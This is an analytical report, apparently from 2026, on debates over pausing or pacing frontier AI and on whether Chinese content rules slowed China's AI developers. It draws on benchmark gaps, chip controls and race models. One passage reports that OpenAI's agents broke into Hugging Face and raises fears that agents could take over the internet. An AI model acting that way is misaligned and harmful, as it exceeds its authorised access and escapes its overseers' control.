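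Anthropic conceded that a single company could pause immediately. It thought such a pause would change which company led but would not start the wider deliberation that the world lacks.

Anthropic also expects verification to be harder than in nuclear arms control, because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. Barnett is more hopeful about detecting large training runs, though finding a data centre does not show what its chips are doing. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union scrapped a class of missiles, to show that verification can work. But the company adds that such arrangements took decades to build, and that AI developers don't have that long.

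Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) summarises the blueprint for a federal framework that OpenAI published on June 2. OpenAI accepted that recursive self-improvement would be hard to govern but saw only preliminary signs of it. It wanted elected governments, rather than any single company or interest group, to decide how fast AI develops. Anthropic, by contrast, had described when it would join a pause. Also on June 2, the White House issued an executive order that favoured voluntary partnerships over compulsory clearance of new models, so the government was not about to set the pace as OpenAI wanted.

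### The Pacing the Frontier statement

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted that by mid-July the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. On July 28 employees of these and other companies released an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (full text in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories warned that AI research might soon be automated and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They said society might need "the option to buy time", but that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody had the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately.

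They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop those tools. They named no threshold or date, and they did not promise that their employers would slow down.

*Pacing the Frontier* gained signatories quickly. A copy that akrolsmir (2026) made late on July 28 lists 1,134, of whom 267 are anonymous. Of all the signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. TheZvi counted 1,224 signatories a day later, and quotes an estimate that about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Many senior employees had signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

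Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped with the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The statement is therefore good evidence that people inside the companies are worried, but its wording was unlikely to constrain the companies much.

The signatories wanted different things. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while a colleague signed on the understanding that nobody would stop permanently. Jason Wolfe, also of OpenAI, argued that stronger domestic transparency should come first, because the public cannot decide on the pace of AI without knowing how companies train models and use them internally. He thought verifiable international coordination should then build on that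 transparency.

Experts told Nolan why employees had turned to the government. A company that slows alone may fall behind less cautious rivals, and there is no neutral body to confirm that the others have slowed too. Government-backed rules could apply to every company at once.

### The promises of September

In January 2026, Amodei thought that slowing AI was fundamentally impossible because autocracies would continue if democracies held back. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) describes how much his view had changed by September 12. That day, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development over the summer and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar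 but more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet.

His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
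3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed unilaterally to only the first step, which does not slow anything but would help outsiders check a later promise to slow down.

According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Elon Musk and Altman agreed with Amodei within three hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that evening. Altman said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that he saw no need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. He expected progress to remain rapid but slower than it could be, because monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) are costly. None of the four said how much their companies would slow down, or for how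 long.

Critics asked who would be in charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but did not want the industry to police itself, especially under the guidance of the man whose company was winning the race. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies in one country would write the rules under an antitrust waiver. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution pointed out that companies would control the evaluators' access until they made firm, public commitments.

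For the third step, Amodei described four possible agreements with rival governments, which Huamani and Chan list from easiest to hardest. Governments could ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. They could require tests before release, perhaps through a global standards body. They could set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Or they could substantially limit the overall rate of AI development, up to a full pause. Amodei likes the speed limit because a country gives up little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". He compares it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

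He also accepts a limit on what democracies can do without China. If they slow down by more than their lead, he writes, Chinese projects will pull ahead. Suppose the lead is six months and Chinese developers keep going at full speed. If American developers worked at half speed, they would do six months' work in a year, and the Chinese would then draw level. At three-quarters speed, the Americans would stay ahead for two years and do 18 months' work in that time. The gentler slowdown lasts longer, but both delay American progress by six months, the length of the lead, before the Chinese catch up.

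Amodei thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If the AI Futures Project is right that China would catch up about a year after an American halt, democracies acting without China could gain at most about one year. Gaining a second would require an agreement with China or a longer lead.

In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wanted Congress to legislate for risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits against full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That condition differs from the one in June, when Anthropic expected to pause if its competitors did.

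### Proposals for a worldwide halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, wants far more. Its president, Nate Soares, said in comments quoted by TheZvi that the July statement was decent by the standards of 2024 but too soft. He wrote that some experts put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2 to 20% and others at over 90%, and that officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed in that way about its risk of collapse. He also saw little use in security measures or oversight once machines were rapidly improving themselves.

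If he is right, it hardly matters which country builds superintelligence. A national halt might delay the disaster, but only a halt covering every capable country would prevent it. MIRI therefore proposes an international agreement to forbid superintelligence until developers can build it safely. It accepts that the world would forgo useful AI, that the United States would give up its lead, and that inspections might expose secrets. Companies and financial markets would lose money, and governments might abuse some of the new powers, though MIRI thinks the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule. It considers these drawbacks less serious than the danger of a race.

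The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, has proposed a *conditional AI safety treaty* that would let development continue at first. Signatories would place training above a compute threshold under close oversight. A network of national AI safety institutes would audit the models and the companies, and could order a pause if it found the risk unacceptable. Governments that doubt the danger could sign this more easily than a halt, since they would have to pause only if the auditors found such a risk. But the auditors would have to recognise the danger in time, and a government in the lead would have to obey them when it had the most to lose by pausing.

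### Saving the lead for later

PauseAI advises individual countries to act immediately, but some people who also want an international agreement object that slowing down now would use up part of a country's lead while models are weaker. They argue that once AI is strong enough to be dangerous, a country can stop to fix a problem only if it is well ahead of its rivals. For example, if a country with a six-month lead halts for four months today, it could have only two months left when a halt matters most.

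On this view, a unilateral slowdown that narrows the gap between the United States and China might also make an agreement harder to reach. Each government could forbid its companies to build an AI that might overthrow it, but in a close race leaders would need to be much more certain of the danger to do so than if they had no competitor.

The view that slowing alone fails could be wrong in three ways. The other country might gain a large enough lead to be careful itself. It might feel less hurried and slow down too. Or it might slow down because it had been copying the country that slowed first. People who make the timing argument think the first two are possible but less likely. They see some truth in the third, but still expect the gap between the countries to shrink, and expect the other country to lose speed mainly in the early period, when delay is worth least.

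They compare the problem to nuclear disarmament. A country can scrap some warheads as a gesture of good faith and still deter an attack, but NATO would be foolish to destroy all its weapons and hope that Russia and China did the same. By this reasoning, a small, reversible slowdown might be a sensible gesture. The objection applies to a unilateral halt that lasts until rivals catch up. It also applies to campaigning for such a halt in the hope of getting a treaty, because the campaign might succeed at home and fail abroad.

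### The case for staying ahead

The other camp starts from the same lead and wants to keep it. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, and other prominent Silicon Valley figures answered Amodei in September that a slowdown would let adversaries who didn't share his worries catch up. Berkowitz observed that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund, had already turned this into an argument about safety in 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that the greatest dangers would come from a tight race, in which each side would abandon caution for fear that the other would get superintelligence first. He thought that every month of lead would give democracies more room for error, and that only American leadership offered a realistic way to reach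 an agreement against the spread of superintelligence.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent applied the same reasoning to diplomacy in May 2026, when he said that the United States could hold talks with China on AI because it was ahead. The leading country has something to offer, such as chips or access to models, and the country behind has more reason to accept limits if it expects to lose the race. But the country behind may also refuse terms that would fix its inferior position, as Friedman argued about *AI 2040*, so a lead may help start talks without producing an agreement.

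Anthropic made a similar case that month. It argued that democracies had to lead in AI because authoritarian governments would otherwise shape the rules for it, and that the United States mainly had to avoid wasting its advantage. Its executives repeated part of this alongside Amodei's September essay. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes Sarah Heck, the company's head of public policy, asking the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China. She also wanted a national law letting officials test frontier models and block unsafe ones. Anthropic is partly in both camps, since it wants a longer lead and a joint agreement on how fast to use that lead.

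The safety argument for a lead works only if the leader would at some point slow down. A government that would never give up any of its lead gets no extra time for safety, however far ahead it is. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both say what the extra time would be for. Many others who want to stay ahead do not say under what conditions they would slow down.

They also have economic reasons. Axios estimated in the summer that about 40% of the American stock market depended on expectations about AI, and that a record third of the country's wealth was in the same shares. A slowdown could therefore hurt many households even if China slowed equally.

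Others who hold this view distrust the people asking for restraint. According to Fudan University, Sacks accused Anthropic of using talk of danger to get rules that would suppress cheaper open-source competitors. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei's plan would concentrate enormous power in Anthropic. A company can have selfish reasons for a sound proposal, so these accusations do not settle whether slowing would help, but they are relevant to who should write the rules.

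The Trump administration responded to the September essays with an executive order and an accord at the White House on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary promise of internal controls, audits and board oversight. A company can adopt all of these without slowing down. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and self-policing.

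### Is an agreement worth waiting for?

The camps disagree most about whether governments could reach and enforce an agreement. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Huamani and Chan that the necessary cooperation was "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. Fudan University gives more specific reasons: companies can train models secretly in private data centres, several generations of models may appear while diplomats negotiate, and thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups also work on AI.

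The last of these is the weakest objection to a limit on frontier models, because few of those groups can afford the chips to train one. Military use is a greater obstacle. On May 1 the US Department of Defense announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to use their AI on classified networks. The agreements concern the use of models, but a government that relies on a company for secret work will hesitate to let foreign inspectors into that company.

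Even an enforceable agreement may not seem worthwhile to people who think the danger is remote. The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that Anthropic's evidence in June showed faster programming under human supervision, which is very different from a machine that improves itself. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that today's language models lack the understanding of the physical world that general intelligence needs. If they are right, a joint pause would sacrifice medical and economic benefits for little in return. Soares's view, by contrast, implies that no lead is worth keeping. Amodei's speed limit is meant for people between these positions, since it would sacrifice fewer benefits than a pause and still slow the process he fears most.

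Another objection to supporting only a joint slowdown is that waiting for a treaty can become an excuse for doing nothing at home. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, five days after publishing its conditions for a pause. The release broke no promise, because nobody had met the conditions. But a company or government that sets such conditions can support a pause for years without ever having to begin one. Sacks, who opposes slowing, made a similar point in September when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for Washington.

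The case against slowing alone also does not apply to many domestic measures. Outside evaluators, incident reports, and tests that can keep an unsafe model off the market need not shrink a lead by much. Amodei wrote that his steps need not be taken strictly in order, and by November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators without any agreement with China.

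## Whether content rules slowed China's developers

Abiri and Huang predicted in 2023 that China's rules would make its companies develop and launch models more slowly. The rules could delay launches without slowing development, because they exempt models that the public cannot use, and a company waiting for approval can keep training. Launches were delayed by a few months in 2023, but it is much harder to find any effect on how capable Chinese models became.

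### The wait before launch

Baidu gave invited users a limited version of its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023. The public had to wait until August, when regulators approved a first batch of eight models. By then ChatGPT had been available for nine months. The German research institute MERICS, in *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble*, attributes this late start to heavy state requirements.

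Baidu spent most of those months waiting for rules that did not yet exist. Regulators approved the first models in the same month that the Interim Measures took effect. The China Project's *This is the state of generative AI in China*, which draws on conversations with leading developers in 2023, reports a dozen or so approvals within weeks and finds no slowdown in development or deployment. Companies that depend on a regulator's goodwill have reason not to complain about it, but the quick approvals support their account. The same article notes that developers were concentrating on products for particular industries, where content rules matter less. The rules may therefore have affected which products companies launched, as well as when they launched them.

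Approvals then became more frequent. MERICS counted 117 approved models by about mid-2024. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan 2025), a history for the Carnegie Endowment, reports 64 filings for 2023 and 238 for 2024, or about 14 a month in the rules' first four and a half months and 20 a month in 2024. These totals don't show how long each company waited or how many gave up.

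Evidence on how long individual companies waited is anecdotal. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that the official tests took months of trial and error, according to The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*. Companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would refuse to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report from the same week summarised in Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances*. The published standard requires only 500 questions that the model should refuse, so officials apparently expected 10 to 20 times the written minimum.

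If a reviewer needs one minute per answer, reviewing 70,000 answers takes roughly 1,170 hours, or three weeks for a team of ten. Several failed attempts could extend this to months, which would hurt a small start-up. For a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, the labour is a minor expense and the delay matters more.

A company may also face the delay only once per service. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, writes that China reviews services before release but does not review later changes. If so, a developer can improve the model behind an approved chatbot without waiting for another review.

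### What the Arena points measure

The most widely repeated figures on the capability gap come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The figure of 39 points for March 2026 is right, but the figure of 1,300 points for May 2023 is a misreading. The report uses scores from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. A method borrowed from chess ratings turns the votes into points.

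GPT-4, the leading American model, scored over 1,300 and the best Chinese model under 1,000, so the gap was somewhat more than 300 points (Rogelberg, 2026, *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*). Hajdari reports that the gap shrank "from more than 1,300 points", but 1,300 was roughly GPT-4's score.

On the usual chess rating scale, a 300-point lead means voters should prefer the leader's answer about 85% of the time. With a 39-point lead, they should prefer it only about 56% of the time. The commonly quoted lead of 2.7% is less informative because the scale has no natural zero, so adding 1,000 points to every Arena score would change the percentage but not the gap in points.

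The gap between the best Chinese and American models narrowed mostly in the first year and a half under the Interim Measures. In February 2025 DeepSeek's R1 scored 1,400 and the best American model scored 1,405. Over the following year the gap ranged from almost nothing to a few per cent.

But Arena measures which answers people like. Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that developers can adapt their models to the site, so a high rank may partly reflect that adaptation. Voters also have trouble telling two models apart when both answer everyday questions well, even if one is much better at difficult work.

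### The gap in months

Other measures show a wider gap between Chinese and American models. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, estimating both the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model. By this index, American developers built every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

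The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, uses a similar statistical method on tests of its own choosing. CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind American models, whereas DeepSeek's published results put it level with ones only two months old. CAISI attributes the difference to the choice of tests. It picked its benchmarks before seeing any results and included some that developers could not have trained on. In one unpublished test, in which models rewrite a program in another language, DeepSeek's model scored 44%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On published competition mathematics the three were almost equal. DeepSeek acknowledged in its technical paper that it trailed by three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

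Estimates of how far Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, trailed the US frontier depend heavily on the index used. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 calculated a gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's index but only 1.2 to 1.6 months on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. The Artificial Analysis index gave much weight to short programming tasks and to work by AI agents, where Kimi K3 was strong. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 performed well below the leading American models on cyber tasks (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

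All these figures measure how long ago an American model first reached the level that a Chinese model has now. A government deciding how long it can slow down needs to know how long China would take to reach today's American level, which can be longer. By scaling01's central estimates, the two fastest-improving Chinese developers would match Claude Mythos Preview between eight and nine months after its release in April.

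Later reports showed the gap narrowing and then widening. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence's measure of the gap fell from 9% in May to 6% in June. By October it was about 3%, according to the state newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Two months later, Chinese models had dropped out of the top ten at Artificial Analysis. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reports that the best of them, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, a gap of 18 points, compared with 4 in January.

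| Date | Measure | Best Chinese model behind best American model |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Arena votes (Stanford HAI) | More than 300 points |
| February 2025 | Arena votes (Stanford HAI) | 5 points |
| 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI's index | 7 months on average |
| March 2026 | Arena votes (Stanford HAI) | 39 points |
| April 2026 | CAISI's tests | About 8 months |
| July 2026 | Epoch AI's index (scaling01) | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
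| October 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence (China Daily) | About 3% |
| December 2026 | Artificial Analysis (Huxiu) | 18 points |

The gap's rise from 4 to 18 points partly reflects a harder test. Artificial Analysis now gives 60% of the weight to unpublished questions and 55% to complex agent tasks, both of which are difficult for Chinese models. But the gap also grew from 12 to 18 points in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese models may lag by up to nine months.

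When a follower's lag in months stays steady, the follower is advancing as fast as the leader did through the same levels of capability. Chinese developers roughly kept pace with American ones from 2023 to the middle of 2026, and they narrowed the gap on Arena. If content rules slowed them, something else must have made up for it.

### Chips and money

The United States restricted chip exports to China ten months before the Interim Measures took effect, so Chinese developers met both constraints at almost the same time. The chip controls did little at first because, as Singer and Sheehan explain, Chinese companies had built up stocks and Nvidia designed new chips to stay within the limits. The China Project also expected little effect in the short to medium term. Tencent estimated in 2023 that one of Nvidia's new chips would cut its training times by more than half.

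The shortage became more serious later. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 4 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek's R1 and about 4.2 × 10^24 for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. OpenAI had used roughly five times as many for GPT-4 two years earlier, and xAI used nearly 90 times as many as R1 for Grok 3. According to 2025 reports cited by Singer and Sheehan, the US government also tightened its limits on the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for China, and DeepSeek expected a lack of good chips to delay a new model. By Huxiu's figures, OpenAI now has more than 36 times DeepSeek's computing power.

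Leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly named chips as their main constraint. David Feith, who reports this for the Hudson Institute, favours export controls and so has an interest in showing that they work. The hardware figures do support him. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that Nvidia's H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20. But Chinese executives have a political reason to criticise US rules but not their own government's.

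Beijing causes some of the shortage itself. In September 2025 the CAC reportedly told large technology companies to stop ordering a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, which fits the hard line on Nvidia imports that Schaefer describes. Officials want companies to buy Chinese chips, but Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a state research academy, told China Daily that these chips often use different software systems, so developers spend extra time adapting their models. This policy probably holds back Chinese models more directly than the filing tests do, but it is meant to build up China's chip industry. It may also slow developers less over time. Gul (2026) reports in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that Meituan, a food-delivery company, trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips.

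American companies also have far more private capital. Rogelberg puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to one. The Chinese figure omits state funds, which are large. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* lists both limited capital and export controls among the reasons for China's shortage of computing power, especially among start-ups.

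Regulation could slow development by discouraging investment, because an investor who fears that officials will block a product may not pay for the training run. Singer and Sheehan report that venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in the year to the first quarter of 2025, and they mention regulatory scrutiny as one reason. But they also name slow growth and geopolitical uncertainty, and the CAC had sped up its approvals by then.

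### Help from other people's models

Distillation and open weights, by contrast, helped China's developers move faster. MERICS observed that they based the design of many early models on open American ones, especially Meta's Llama. Later they published strong open models of their own, and each could learn from the others. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, describes open development and rapid deployment as China's strategy under chip limits. By Epoch AI's index, the best open models from any country have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, so even a company that trains nothing from scratch can start fairly close to the frontier.

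scaling01 finds that Chinese developers had been improving faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025, despite having fewer chips. Distillation is one possible explanation, since Anthropic has traced attempts to distil its models to Chinese laboratories. Catching up is also easier than leading, and developers can train for the kinds of task that a popular index tests.

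Since April 2026, the White House, Congress and the leading American companies have acted against distillation. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes distillation as a widely accepted technique and objects to the American charge of theft. Ahmed lists this crackdown and export controls among the pressures on Chinese laboratories in November.

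American release decisions also affect the gap. In July scaling01 suspected that Kimi K3 looked so close partly because American companies were holding back their best models while the law was unclear. If so, some of the summer narrowing and some of the autumn widening reflect when American companies released models rather than changes in China. American developers have also used AI to speed up their own research. Huxiu reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26%.

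### Carnegie's four periods

Chinese policy also became looser while the gap was closing. Singer and Sheehan divide it into four periods:

| Period | Policy |
|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Heavy investment and little regulation |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Crackdown on technology companies; first rules on algorithms |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Looser rules to help companies catch up |
| Since early 2025 | Renewed confidence and some new controls, in a weak economy |

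They see a cycle behind these changes, in which Chinese leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and the economy is growing, and loosen it when they feel weak. In 2021, with growth above 8% and Chinese companies ahead in facial recognition, strict rules seemed to carry little risk. Then ChatGPT showed that China had fallen behind in language models, growth dropped to 3.1% in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023. The milder final text of the Measures followed open criticism from scholars and quiet lobbying from companies.

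Officials may also have become less afraid of chatbots. Singer and Sheehan suggest that a chatbot's forbidden answer about Tiananmen reaches one user, while a social media post can reach millions. A regulator who thinks this way can tolerate a few forbidden answers.

This cycle makes it harder to tell how much the rules affected developers. If Beijing relaxes its rules whenever its developers fall behind, strict rules will tend to coincide with a small gap even if they do some harm. The crackdown from 2020 to 2022 may also have set Chinese developers back more than the chatbot rules did, though Singer and Sheehan do not make this claim. In those years the government fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and investigated other large technology companies while OpenAI was developing the models behind ChatGPT. But the Chinese companies also had their own reasons for concentrating on other kinds of AI.

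Since DeepSeek's success, some controls have returned. Officials in Zhejiang province reportedly screen the company's potential investors, and some of its employees have handed in their passports. These measures could slow research by limiting funding and contact with foreign scientists, but they protect a national asset and have little to do with chatbot content.

### Does censorship make a model worse at other things?

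Content rules could still lower capability if training a model to avoid political subjects damaged its other skills or took effort away from improving them. Axios makes the second argument, that developers who search their data for sensitive material and build guardrails have less time and computing power to make models faster and more useful. This is plausible, but Axios cites no experiment.

Work by the American company Perplexity in February 2025 offers a rough test of whether censorship weakened DeepSeek's R1 model. Perplexity took R1's open weights, trained the model further to answer questions on subjects censored in China, and then repeated standard tests of mathematics and reasoning. The scores stayed about the same. If censorship had been suppressing R1's general ability, removing it might have raised the scores. However, further training may not recover something the model never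 learned in its original training.

The security company CrowdStrike found a narrower problem in November 2025. It asked R1 to write programs and added politically sensitive details that were irrelevant to the task. Without such details, about 19% of the programs had serious security flaws. When the prompt said the customer was in Tibet, about 27% did. CrowdStrike suspected the increase was a side effect of political training but could not confirm it. Even if it was, the increase appears when a prompt mentions a sensitive subject, which most programming and research tasks do not.

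CAISI's results also show little sign of a general handicap. DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched the best American models on mathematics and science questions but fell behind on abstract reasoning, cyber tasks and long programming work. Less training on difficult tasks would explain this pattern more easily than political censorship would. Developers can also keep much of the censorship outside the model, as DeepSeek does with filters in its online service.

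### Comparisons that could isolate the rules

Measuring the effect of the rules requires an estimate of how Chinese models would have developed without them. Because the rules exempt non-public models, a researcher could compare companies that serve the public with companies that sell only to businesses, before and after August 2023, and check that both groups had similar chips and funding. The comparison would be imperfect, since the largest developers do both and some companies may have chosen business customers because of the rules.

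If some provincial offices of the CAC were slower than others for reasons unrelated to the quality of local companies, their applicants would form a natural experiment. When a company releases a model's weights before it receives approval for the matching chatbot, the time between the two dates is also a fairly direct measure of the delay to the public service.

Singer and Sheehan describe how policy and industry developed in parallel but do not estimate what would have happened under other rules. MERICS and Axios attribute delays to regulation without a comparison group. The benchmark series do not provide one either, because the scores reflect the combined effect of regulation and everything else that influenced the models.

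Stanford HAI's Arena scores allow a crude comparison with Europe. In March 2026 the best model from the French company Mistral scored 1,416, below DeepSeek at 1,424 and Alibaba at 1,449. Mistral needs no political approval for its models' answers and can buy Nvidia's best chips. It has much less money than the leading American companies, so its score alone is weak evidence of the effect of China's rules. But the score shows that a developer without those rules can trail the frontier by as much as the Chinese companies do.

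### The prediction of 2023

Abiri and Huang were right that companies would launch later, at least in the year they were writing. But what regulators did next fits less well with a deliberate slowdown. They approved the first services within weeks of the rules taking effect and more each month after that. If they had wanted to slow the technology, they could have left applications unanswered. Their conduct fits a government that was willing to accept some delay for political control but tried to keep the delay short.

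The available measures cannot rule out that Chinese developers would have drawn level sooner, or stayed level for longer, without the rules. But a hidden slowdown would not produce the respite that Abiri and Huang described, because other governments have to notice that China has slowed before they feel less hurried. Until the autumn of 2026 they mostly read that China was catching up. The wider gap in December might reassure some of them, but its most likely causes are American: chip controls, action against distillation and faster research at the leading companies.

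## How rival countries respond when one slows

No government has yet slowed its frontier developers long enough for anyone to see how a rival country would react. The available evidence comes from mathematical models of races and from OpenAI, which paused some of its training in 2026.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Taking more precautions therefore makes a team less likely to win but reduces the risk of disaster if it does.

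A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. With full enmity, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.3 and still win, because the follower would lose even with no precautions. The chance of disaster is then 70%. If enmity is only 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6. The follower could still win by taking very few precautions, but it would gain nothing by replacing a fairly safe AI with its own dangerous one. In general, the leader can choose a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity level, up to a maximum of 1.

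If the leader in the full-enmity case slows down and takes every precaution, the follower can win with any safety level below 0.7. If the follower takes no more risk than it needs to win, the chance of disaster falls from 70% to about 30%. Slowing unilaterally makes the world safer in this example, but the leader loses and values that result at zero. It would therefore race, unless it minded losing less.

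The table shows the chance of disaster that Armstrong and colleagues' formulas imply when μ is 1, which means that skipping all precautions gives as much advantage as going from the lowest skill to the highest.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
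| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity and fewer teams reduce the danger here. The danger is also lower when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are, because a team that knows it is weak, or knows that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks. This complicates the case for countries inspecting each other's AI projects, though the paper adds that secrecy can prevent the trust an agreement needs.

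Governments differ from these teams in three important ways. The teams choose once, whereas a government can watch a rival for months and change course. In the model only the winner can cause a disaster, but a country that comes second might still finish its own AI and lose control of it. Governments also disagree about how dangerous each safety level is, while the teams all accept the same estimate.

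*Racing to the Precipice* leaves some room for caution because losing to a careful rival can be better than winning recklessly. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result. If a failed AI would ruin everyone no matter who built it, a player expects the same loss whether it or its rival deploys first. The size of that loss therefore doesn't affect the decision, and both players race. A government's choice thus depends partly on whether it thinks its own restraint would lower the risk or only change who causes the disaster. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is restrained too.

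Rivals might also slow down partway. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan models three companies that each put half their computing power into making AI more capable. When one company cuts this share almost to zero, the other two cut theirs to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If all three cut their shares almost to zero, it falls to 6%. After a small cut by one company, rivals slow down if the prize for winning is large compared with the business they would keep anyway, and speed up if it is small. These numbers are illustrative, not forecasts, and the model concerns companies under one government.

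### What a follower learns from the leader

In the 2013 model, each team's capability is independent of the others'. But Chinese developers learn from American ones through distillation, published methods and possibly theft. If American progress stops, Chinese developers will eventually have nothing new to learn from the Americans.

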